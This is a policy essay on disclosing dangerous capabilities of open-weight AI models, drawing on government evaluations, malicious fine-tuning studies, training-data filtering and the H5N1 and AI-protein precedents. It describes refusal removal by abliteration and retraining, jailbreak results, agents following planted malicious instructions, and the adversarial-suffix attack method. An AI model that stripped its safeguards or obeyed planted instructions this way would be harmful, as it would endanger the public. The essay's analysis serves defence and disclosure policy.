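Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and a few days later an evaluator finds that the model can coach a novice through a virologist's laboratory work. If the model were closed, the company could add a filter, search its records for misuse, close accounts or switch the model off. As AISI notes, publishing the weights permanently removes these options. Anyone with the files can share them, run them unmonitored, and retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They can also use a technique called abliteration to find the internal activity behind refusals and remove it.

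This permanence is part of the appeal. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can alter or discontinue its copy or one held by a criminal.

### Who can still act

The developer can close its hosted service, take down the download page, warn people and build its next model differently. But it may not want to do any of this, and it may be abroad. The US Commerce Department could order Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. It can't do the same to Moonshot AI in Beijing, but China's government could. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It isn't clear that publishing a general-purpose model would count as such an export.

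The developer has the most control just before it releases the weights. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. It launched the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same way in October and promised in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November, eleven days after the launch. During those eleven days, Moonshot could still have cancelled the release or changed the model.

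Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete the files. This stops casual users from finding them and works best in the first hours, before other people post copies elsewhere.

Cloud providers have some control over the largest models because running them takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and few criminals own that many. A provider can check who rents that much hardware and refuse to offer a given model, although customers can go to a less careful provider. This check doesn't work for smaller models, which need less hardware, and using a copy hosted by someone else is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19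 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Even warning a model's legitimate users is difficult, because nobody has a list of them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. The remaining option is to warn organizations that can defend against the threat, such as hospital networks and DNA suppliers. They can act without the developer's cooperation, but they need time.

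### What government testers have published

CAISI has tested Chinese open-weight models since 2025, when President Trump directed it, in his AI Action Plan, to evaluate them and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's first report, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

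CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which solved 50.5% of tasks in a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers CAISI's 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI then assessed GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of the release of its weights (CAISI, 2026).

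British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the model's weights were due for release. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot then released the weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

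| Model | Release | Results published | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | Spring 2026 | About eight months behind leading American models overall |
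| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Hacking ability equal to a closed model four months older |
| Kimi K3 | Service 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32 on average; best American models reached 28.5 |

None of these reports was delayed until a patch existed. This was reasonable, since the developers couldn't repair copies that other people held, and the scores don't show how to carry out an attack. An attacker could also find out what DeepSeek V3.1 could do by downloading and testing it.

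The reports also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first one as proof that "American AI dominates", and the tests covered cost and Chinese propaganda as well as danger. Some results therefore matter more to a business choosing a supplier than to someone planning for attacks. One is the 94% figure, because an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

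To measure the American models' full capability, CAISI switched off their outer safeguards, which the public can't do. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets all the capability that CAISI measured, while an ordinary customer of a closed model with the same score has to get past its filters. An attacker may therefore get as much usable capability from an open model that is four months behind as from a closed one. CAISI also left every model's trained refusals in place, so it didn't measure the worst that a determined user could do with GLM-5.2.

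Publication depends on continued government support. In August 2026, Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked Lutnick about press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments (Khanna, 2026). CAISI had lost two directors since April, one after four days. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants a firmer commitment to publish. Its *Red Lines* (2026) warned that at least seven Chinese developers were producing highly capable open-weight models. It recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release, according to a Chinese translation carried by Huxiu (2026).

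CAISI took 31 days to publish its GLM-5.2 results, nine of them after it had finished the work. Three days is enough to run standard benchmarks, but probably not to learn what a skilled person could get from the model. A quick first result followed by a fuller one would serve defenders better than either alone.

### Testing the worst case before release

While a developer still has the only copy of a model, it can remove the safeguards itself and retrain the model to do harm, to see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025, because it assumed that others would do the same after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

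1. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests.
2. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat, rewarding it for good answers.
3. For hacking, they let it run code and trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with other open and closed models.

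In both fields the retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. It added at most slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open-weight models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a better test than checking whether the finished model refuses, because it measures what an attacker could end up with. But OpenAI ran it only once, with 2025 methods, and the weights will be available indefinitely, so somebody in 2028 can retrain gpt-oss with better techniques and connect it to better tools. OpenAI was also judging its own product and had good reasons to want to release it.

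### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If users can undo whatever a developer adds at the end of training, the developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents that could help with biological threats. The filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%. It made the models much worse at answering questions related to such threats, without noticeably harming their other abilities.

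The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training. In tests on other models, further training had undone unlearning within 16 steps.

However, filtering has a serious gap. The filtered models could use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find what its developer had left out. In OpenAI's biology test, the model had a web browser for this kind of search. The filtered models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may work out more of the missing material on its own.

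Hacking skills are harder to filter out of a model than biological knowledge. Moonshot noticed that Kimi's ability to exploit flaws kept rising during training, although the company had not set out to teach it to hack. Maier explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before releasing K3.1 Pro but kept ordinary programming tasks.

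Moonshot compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without the filtering. For each task, the models got the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one on 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but this would barely hinder an attacker with a choice of targets. If success on each target were independent, the chance of breaking at least one of two would fall from 99% to 96%.

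Britain's AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's new simulated networks, which have stronger defences than the older ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Five months after the US government restricted Mythos 5, anyone with enough hardware could download and run a model that did about as well on these tests, even though its developer had deliberately weakened it.

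Filtering looks much more useful against biological threats than against hacking. Moonshot's comparison showed that its precautions achieved rather little, but the company deserves credit for publishing the results because few developers have shown what their precautions achieved.

### What a release adds to what is already available

OpenAI and Moonshot both defended their releases partly by comparing them with existing models. This is the marginal-risk argument, that a release matters only for the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. For example, if three downloadable models can already write a certain attack, publishing a fourth adds almost no risk of that attack.

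Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, takes the argument further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). Saxe points out that open models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can strip out their safety training and retrain them for hacking. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them. Restrictions therefore fall mostly on defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe wants American companies to publish weights more readily, partly because leaving that market to others would be risky.

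The argument is sound for a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer may publish a model up to 10% more capable than the best open one. After seven developers each do this in turn, the best open model is nearly twice as capable, though no single release looked reckless. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average, and a month later Kimi K3, which was still well below the frontier, reached step 17.

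Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those models have filters and account monitoring, and K3.1 Pro has neither once it is downloaded. Under Moonshot's rule, the capability of a guarded model released by a closed developer determines how capable an unguarded model Moonshot may release three months later.

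A fixed limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what competitors publish. OpenAI used one alongside its comparisons when it checked gpt-oss against its threshold for "High" capability. Such a limit can still change, but only when defenders are better prepared, for example because DNA suppliers have improved their screening.

Saxe's case is also weaker for biology, where defenders have no equally quick fix. According to Huxiu's account of the CNAS report, DeepSeek-R1 already scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%. The model's weights have been public since January 2025.

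Even in computer security, the optimistic view became harder to defend in October 2026, when a wave of critical vulnerabilities became public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also thought the heavy load on emergency responders looked like the system working. The episode shows how quickly defenders can run short of people, though not that open models were to blame.

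### When to tell defenders and the public

A finder who discovers a danger after a model launches but before its weights are released should tell the developer and the governments concerned on the same day. The release date is the deadline, and delaying the release by even two weeks could prevent a permanent problem. Once the weights are out, the finder should still tell the developer, which may be training a successor, but need not wait for its reply before notifying governments.

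For a well-known model whose weights are already public, notification can only give defenders time to prepare. A long embargo mostly wastes that time, because many people are already testing the model and any of them may find the same thing. The finder can reasonably warn the most exposed agencies and companies in private a few days ahead, then publish the model's name, the kind of danger and the scores, while withholding working attacks and laboratory instructions.

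A longer silence makes sense when few people know what the model can do. Suppose a university group posts a protein-design tool that 200 people have downloaded, and an evaluator finds that it is good at designing toxins. An announcement would send thousands of people to the download page, including some who want to misuse the tool. The evaluator should first ask the university and the hosting site to take the files down, then warn DNA suppliers privately and give them time to adjust their screening.

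Download counts distinguish the two situations only roughly. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads a month after its release as gpt-oss had at the same age. But it was the strongest Chinese model at the time, and specialists were certainly examining it. The evaluator of the protein tool should also watch for signs that someone else has noticed, such as a sudden rise in downloads or a discussion of toxins on a public forum, and should be ready to publish a warning that day.

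## The same capability in many developers' models

Taking one model offline helps little if several other developers' models have the same capability, as they often do. Leading developers train on much the same material, such as public web pages, scientific papers and open-source code, and use similar methods to improve their models' reasoning and programming. Some also train new models on the answers of older ones. A skill that comes from general progress at one company therefore tends to appear at others within months. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic found that even much weaker models could reproduce the result that had led to the shutdown. Finding a dangerous capability in one model is therefore reason to suspect that every model of similar strength has it.

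### Bypasses that transfer

Safeguard bypasses can also carry over from one company's model to another's. The best-known example is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, published in July 2023. They started with open-weight models, whose inner workings they could inspect. Their program added a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request, then kept changing the string to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

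"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tested closed models with strings of text that had made open models comply with many harmful requests. When several strings were tried for each request, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 complied more than 80% of the time, Google's PaLM 2 about two thirds of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. The paper suggests that the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models used to develop the strings, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

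Before publishing, Zou and colleagues notified the companies that ran the closed models. The companies could block the particular strings, but the researchers doubted that anyone could fully patch the underlying weakness.

Later work found that such strings transfer less reliably than this suggests. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested 13 open models and found poor and inconsistent transfer between them. In FAR.AI's 2026 tests, the same toolkit produced cheap universal jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others. A finder should therefore test a bypass on other models rather than assume it works on all of them or only on one.

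Testing a bypass on a company's hosted model leaves a copy of the prompt in that company's records, so the finder has partly disclosed the bypass before deciding whether to disclose it. A bounty programme's confidentiality agreement may also restrict such tests.

### Guidelines for disclosure with many parties

Software developers have the same problem when many products share a component or repeat the same mistake. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, worked with a US Commerce Department agency on guidance for these cases. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) describes httpoxy, a flaw in the way some web servers pass information to other programs. Someone discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated which other products had it until 2016, after an attack appeared.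 The flaw then received 14 separate catalogue numbers.

FIRST recommends using a coordinator when a case involves many vendors. If there are several coordinators, they should choose one to lead. CERT/CC points out that n parties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 parties could need 435 separate conversations. If they all talk only to a coordinator, they need just 30, although the coordinator can become a bottleneck. This arrangement would suit AI developers, who may not want competitors to know what their unreleased models can do. The coordination centre that Longpre and co-authors proposed in 2025 could fill this role.

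The next decision is whom to tell and in what order. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* bases the order on what each party needs to do with the information. Vendors that write the patch usually hear first, because everyone else is waiting for it. Infrastructure operators may also hear early if they can protect themselves before the patch is ready, but telling one operator and not its competitor may be unfair. In 2015 a working group convened by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggested writing down the criteria for whom to include and possibly publishing them (NTIA, 2015).

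When an AI capability has no fix, the developer closest to making an irreversible decision should be told first. For example, a company that plans to publish a model's weights on Friday should be told before one that already sells access to a similar model, because the second company can still restrict access the following week, but nobody can take back published weights. DNA suppliers and other defenders should be told at the same time as the first developer if their preparations will take months.

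The parties also need to publish on the same date. FIRST tells vendors to agree on a time frame in advance and to allow a reasonable embargo, because one vendor's published fix can reveal the same flaw in another's product. Fast vendors may object that their customers stay exposed while slower ones catch up. CERT/CC sees no single right answer, but reminds vendors that they will probably have to cooperate again, and that a vendor that keeps publishing early may be left out next time. The NTIA group warned that fear of exclusion can make everyone wait for the slowest vendor.

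AI developers can avoid much of this delay when they fix a bypass. Attackers can study a published software patch to see what it changed, but a developer can update the filter on a hosted model without showing anyone how it works. Each developer should therefore block the bypass as soon as it can, and the common date should apply only to publication.

If the information leaks early, FIRST advises vendors to find out how much got out, release the fix sooner and tell users how to protect themselves in the meantime. Afterwards, vendors should trace the leak, and an information-sharing group could expel a member that broke its rules. The NTIA group considered a silent leak worse than a public one because defenders still believe they have time. Participants in an AI embargo should therefore agree in advance what evidence of a leak would end it.

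### How the risk of a leak grows

Every extra party can help with the defence but can also leak the secret. If each of n parties independently has a probability p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows this chance for an assumed p of 2% and for the 1 in 1,000 that CERT/CC uses in its illustration.

| Parties told | If each leaks with probability 2% | If each leaks with probability 0.1% |
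|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 30 | 45% | 3% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Nobody knows how likely each party is to leak an AI finding. But even if every party is very reliable, a leak is likely when enough of them know. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If each vendor had an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 81%.

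The formula also helps decide whether to tell one more party. If five parties already know and each has a 2% chance of leaking, a sixth raises the chance of a leak by about 1.8 percentage points. Telling the sixth is worthwhile if its preparations would prevent more than 1.8% of the harm that a leak would cause. A developer with hundreds of millions of users and a similar model would easily meet that test, but a start-up whose model is too weak to have the capability wouldn't, because it has nothing to restrict.

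CERT/CC considers a short embargo more reliable protection than a short list of recipients. If the 2% is each party's risk of leaking per month, telling five parties for six months is about as risky as telling 30 parties for one month. A finder who needs to warn many developers can therefore limit the risk by giving them less time. That is reasonable for a bypass, which developers can block quickly, but it is harder to do when DNA suppliers need months to improve their screening.

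The formula simplifies the real risk. Each company has to involve several people, and some companies have little experience keeping embargoes. Leaks can also share a cause, such as a hacker breaking into the mailing list that all the parties use.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel for telling several AI developers at once. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates their information-sharing agreement to March 2025.

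The agreement covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and "capabilities of concern". The last category matters most here because it lets a developer tell its rivals about a dangerous capability even when nobody has a fix. It includes models' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to help with cyberattacks, and to act on their own.

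Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them improve their models' safety. It gives no count of the warnings and doesn't describe how any member responded to one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which it could do without revealing any jailbreaks.

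Sharing is voluntary, and the members don't include SpaceXAI, the French company Mistral AI or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build leading models, and to set up more channels to governments as needed. For now, an outside evaluator can't assume that a report to one member will reach the other five members, or everyone else with a similar model.

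Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, which makes companies cautious about going further. The Forum's members worked with their lawyers to set the scope of their exchange, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Passing on a jailbreak is probably fairly safe legally. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among six competitors to delay their models or limit who may buy them would be much riskier, even if they made it for safety, because it would restrict supply.

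That is awkward for a capability with no fix, because restricting access is developers' main option. They can lower the legal risk by sharing the evidence and then deciding separately whether to restrict access, or by letting a government ask each of them to act. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections for responsible sharing. Those frameworks should specify whether developers may discuss restrictions with each other in an emergency.

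### Channels between governments

Governments have their own network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China. It deals mainly with how to test models. This work is useful preparation, because a British institute can act faster on a Japanese result if both use the same test, but the network isn't a system for warning members about dangerous findings.

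The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, goes a little further. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI.

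The signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of AI, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A finding that a model can help a novice make a virus could count as such a signal, although the passage doesn't mention biology. But the text names no office to receive alerts and sets no deadline for sending them, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

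They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier to see when several models share a capability. For the sensitive results, the policymakers among them promised confidential channels through which employees and others could raise concerns without retaliation. These channels could help an evaluator who fears losing access to a developer's models.

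The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta can still receive warnings through the Forum. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or signed the Call, so neither gives a finder a way to warn the companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

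### Whether to tell developers in rival states

The case for telling a Chinese developer about a dangerous capability is strongest just before it releases the model's weights, because nobody else can add safeguards or retrain the model in time. Chinese companies have shown some willingness to take precautions. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it tested its controls, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding the finding from these companies also doesn't protect Americans or Europeans, since anyone can download the models and an epidemic would cross borders.

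The main objection is that a warning to a company may also reach its government. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. It isn't clear whether the rule covers a dangerous capability or a jailbreak, but a finder should assume officials could obtain the report. They might use a new hacking technique instead of defending against it, as the NSA might in the United States. A report about an unreleased American model would also show a competitor what is achievable and perhaps how to achieve it.

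CERT/CC sometimes withholds notice from a vendor that it can't trust to cooperate with other vendors. American developers already treat some Chinese developers as adversaries. *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article, reports, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. These companies are unlikely to invite Z.ai to join. But while excluding a software vendor mostly endangers its customers, excluding the developer of an open-weight model endangers people who have never used the model.

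Whether to tell Chinese developers about a finding should depend partly on whose model has the capability. If an evaluator finds that a Chinese company's own model can help a novice make a toxin, telling the company reveals little that it couldn't learn by testing the model, and might persuade it to delay the release. If the finding concerns an unreleased American model, Chinese developers have nothing to restrict yet, so there is less reason to tell them until their own models are close to having the same capability.

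Whom to warn, and how much to tell them, also depends on the hazard. No government gains from letting any novice start an epidemic, so American and Chinese officials have a common interest in keeping that ability out of public models. But governments hack one another, so a warning about hacking skills is more likely to help an attacker. The finder of a hacking capability should usually tell the owners of vulnerable systems first, and give a foreign developer only what it needs to block a bypass of its own safeguards.

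A warning about a biological capability can leave out the dangerous answers and the prompts that produced them. It can name the model, describe the general kind of danger and how much the model helped, and ask the company to delay the release and run its own tests. Even a list of subjects to remove from the training data could guide someone who wants to build a weapon, so the finder should have a specialist agency check the message. An American finder also needs to know whether export control law allows sending it.

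An independent researcher shouldn't have to settle this alone. CAISI and UK AISI could each name a contact at the leading Chinese developers, and a Chinese body could name one for American developers, so that Chinese evaluators could report dangers they find in American models. The three bodies could agree on a short warning form before anyone needs it.

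## Withholding the details: the H5N1 papers and AI-designed proteins

A warning that leaves out the dangerous details is safer to send, but some defenders can't do much without them. Biologists have dealt with this problem in two well-documented cases. In December 2011 the US government asked two journals to publish bird flu research without its methods, but it dropped the request four months later. From 2023 to 2025, researchers at Microsoft and their partners held back part of a finding about AI-designed proteins. They published the rest and let other scientists apply for access to the sensitive part.

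### Two papers about bird flu

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Scientists weren't sure it could ever spread easily between mammals. Two teams made altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both teams' work.

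This finding had no fix either. The virus was already circulating in birds, so health agencies could only watch for similar changes in nature and prepare vaccines.

The main result was public before any government had decided what to do about it. According to the online timeline *H5N1*, *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* reported on Fouchier's work in September 2011. Fouchier informed the NIH and the Dutch government at the end of that month. The NIH then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, to review both papers.

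On 20 December the government announced the board's non-binding advice that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and anything else that would let someone repeat the experiments. The announcement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), added that officials were working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

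The board's members explained their reasoning in *Science* in January. They wanted the public to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that countries could prepare. But they feared that the full methods would help someone make a pandemic virus, and they thought this risk outweighed the benefits of publishing. Their recommendation was unanimous, and they called it unprecedented in the life sciences.

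Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced on 20 January 2012 that they would pause this kind of experiment for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it. The journals held the papers back in the meantime.

### Why the details came out

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, to Geneva in February. They read the full papers and the redacted versions under tight security, and agreed that publishing the redacted versions was "not viable".

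The biggest obstacle was the lack of a system for sharing the details in confidence. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could use the details to recognise dangerous changes in the viruses they collected, but these laboratories were spread over many countries. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, send them the details securely and prevent leaks. The experts saw no way to set this up quickly, and the monitoring was urgent.

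US law made withholding the details harder, even though it had no equivalent of the nuclear secrecy rules for this research. American export rules generally exempt openly published research, but details held back from publication can lose that exemption, so sending them to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. If a US agency had kept the details itself, anyone could have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency would have needed a legal reason to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) warned Congress that a solution designed for one policy area, such as security, might harm another, such as health.

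Removing the methods would also have hidden little. The experts noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. After the press coverage, such a scientist also knew that the experiment had worked.

Secrecy could even have weakened defences against a pandemic. The researchers had obtained their virus samples through a WHO network in which countries with outbreaks send samples to foreign laboratories. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, WHO members had agreed that those countries should share in the benefits of the research. The countries might have become less willing to send samples if the United States had appeared to withhold useful results. AI testing depends on similar goodwill, because an institute that never shares its results can't expect to receive many from others.

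The experts in Geneva preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. They also extended the pause in the experiments (CIDRAP News, *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, 2012). On 29 February Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, announced that the government would ask the board to reconsider (Waters, *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*).

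The board met on 29 and 30 March. By then Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers. The members received unpublished data about the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. To the majority, the revised papers didn't appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also expected the data to help with monitoring and vaccine planning. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus, and that anyone who wanted to could soon misuse it. They doubted that the monitoring system was good enough to benefit from the details in the near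 future.

The board concluded that these two papers were less dangerous than it had thought in December, not that journals should publish recipes for pandemic viruses. It also warned against adding anything to the papers that would make them more dangerous. If the original papers had been clearer about how dangerous the altered viruses were, the dispute might have ended several months sooner. An AI evaluator can avoid the same problem by reporting which steps of a dangerous task the model completed and which it failed.

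### The Dutch export licence

The US health secretary and the director of the NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April, but Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials regarded sending the paper to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology, which required a licence under European Union rules. Fouchier argued that the rules exempt basic science, but he applied under protest and received the licence within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

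A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right. A European evaluator who wants to tell an American developer that its model can help make a pathogen could therefore also face the question of whether a licence is needed, and should ask a lawyer before the tests begin.

### US policy since 2012

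The board had complained that officials noticed the problem only when the papers were ready to print. American policy since then has mostly dealt with risky research earlier, when the government decides what to fund. A policy released on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, required federal agencies to regularly review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017 and began reviewing proposals for such experiments case by case. A broader policy followed in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, until a new policy was ready.

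Trump's order also supported checks on companies that make custom DNA, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). These checks are still mostly voluntary, but a Senate bill that Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2026 would make them compulsory.

The board had urgently requested a secure way to share sensitive scientific details with the people who need them in March 2012, but none of these measures created one. Microsoft's researchers had to design their own when they needed one a decade later.

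### How Microsoft's researchers disclosed their finding

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders no longer recognised it. They worked only on computers and didn't make any of the proteins.

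As in the biological example from the 2024 plan for a coordinator, the suppliers' software mostly looked for similarity to known threats, and the capability itself had no fix. But the software could be improved, so Horvitz and Wittmann treated it as the flawed product.

They approached the chief executives and chief scientists of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which tested the redesigned toxins and confirmed the problem. They also shared their paper privately with a few people in government. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

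Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. The patch was developed for one toxin, so the team needed to know whether the approach would work for others. Specialists from the suppliers, the makers of screening software and a nonprofit joined the project. They tested four screening programs on about 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins, most of them toxins, and improved the programs in response.

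This took about ten months, during which the team kept quiet. Around July 2024 it notified the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. They learned about the flaw and where to get the updated software at the same time, as with an ordinary software patch.

Microsoft's team saved time by relying on computer predictions instead of the laboratory tests in the 2024 plan, but as a result nobody knows how many of the redesigned versions would have been harmful.

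### How well the repair worked

Before the update, the four programs varied widely, and some flagged hardly any of the redesigned proteins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated programs caught an average of 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work like the originals.

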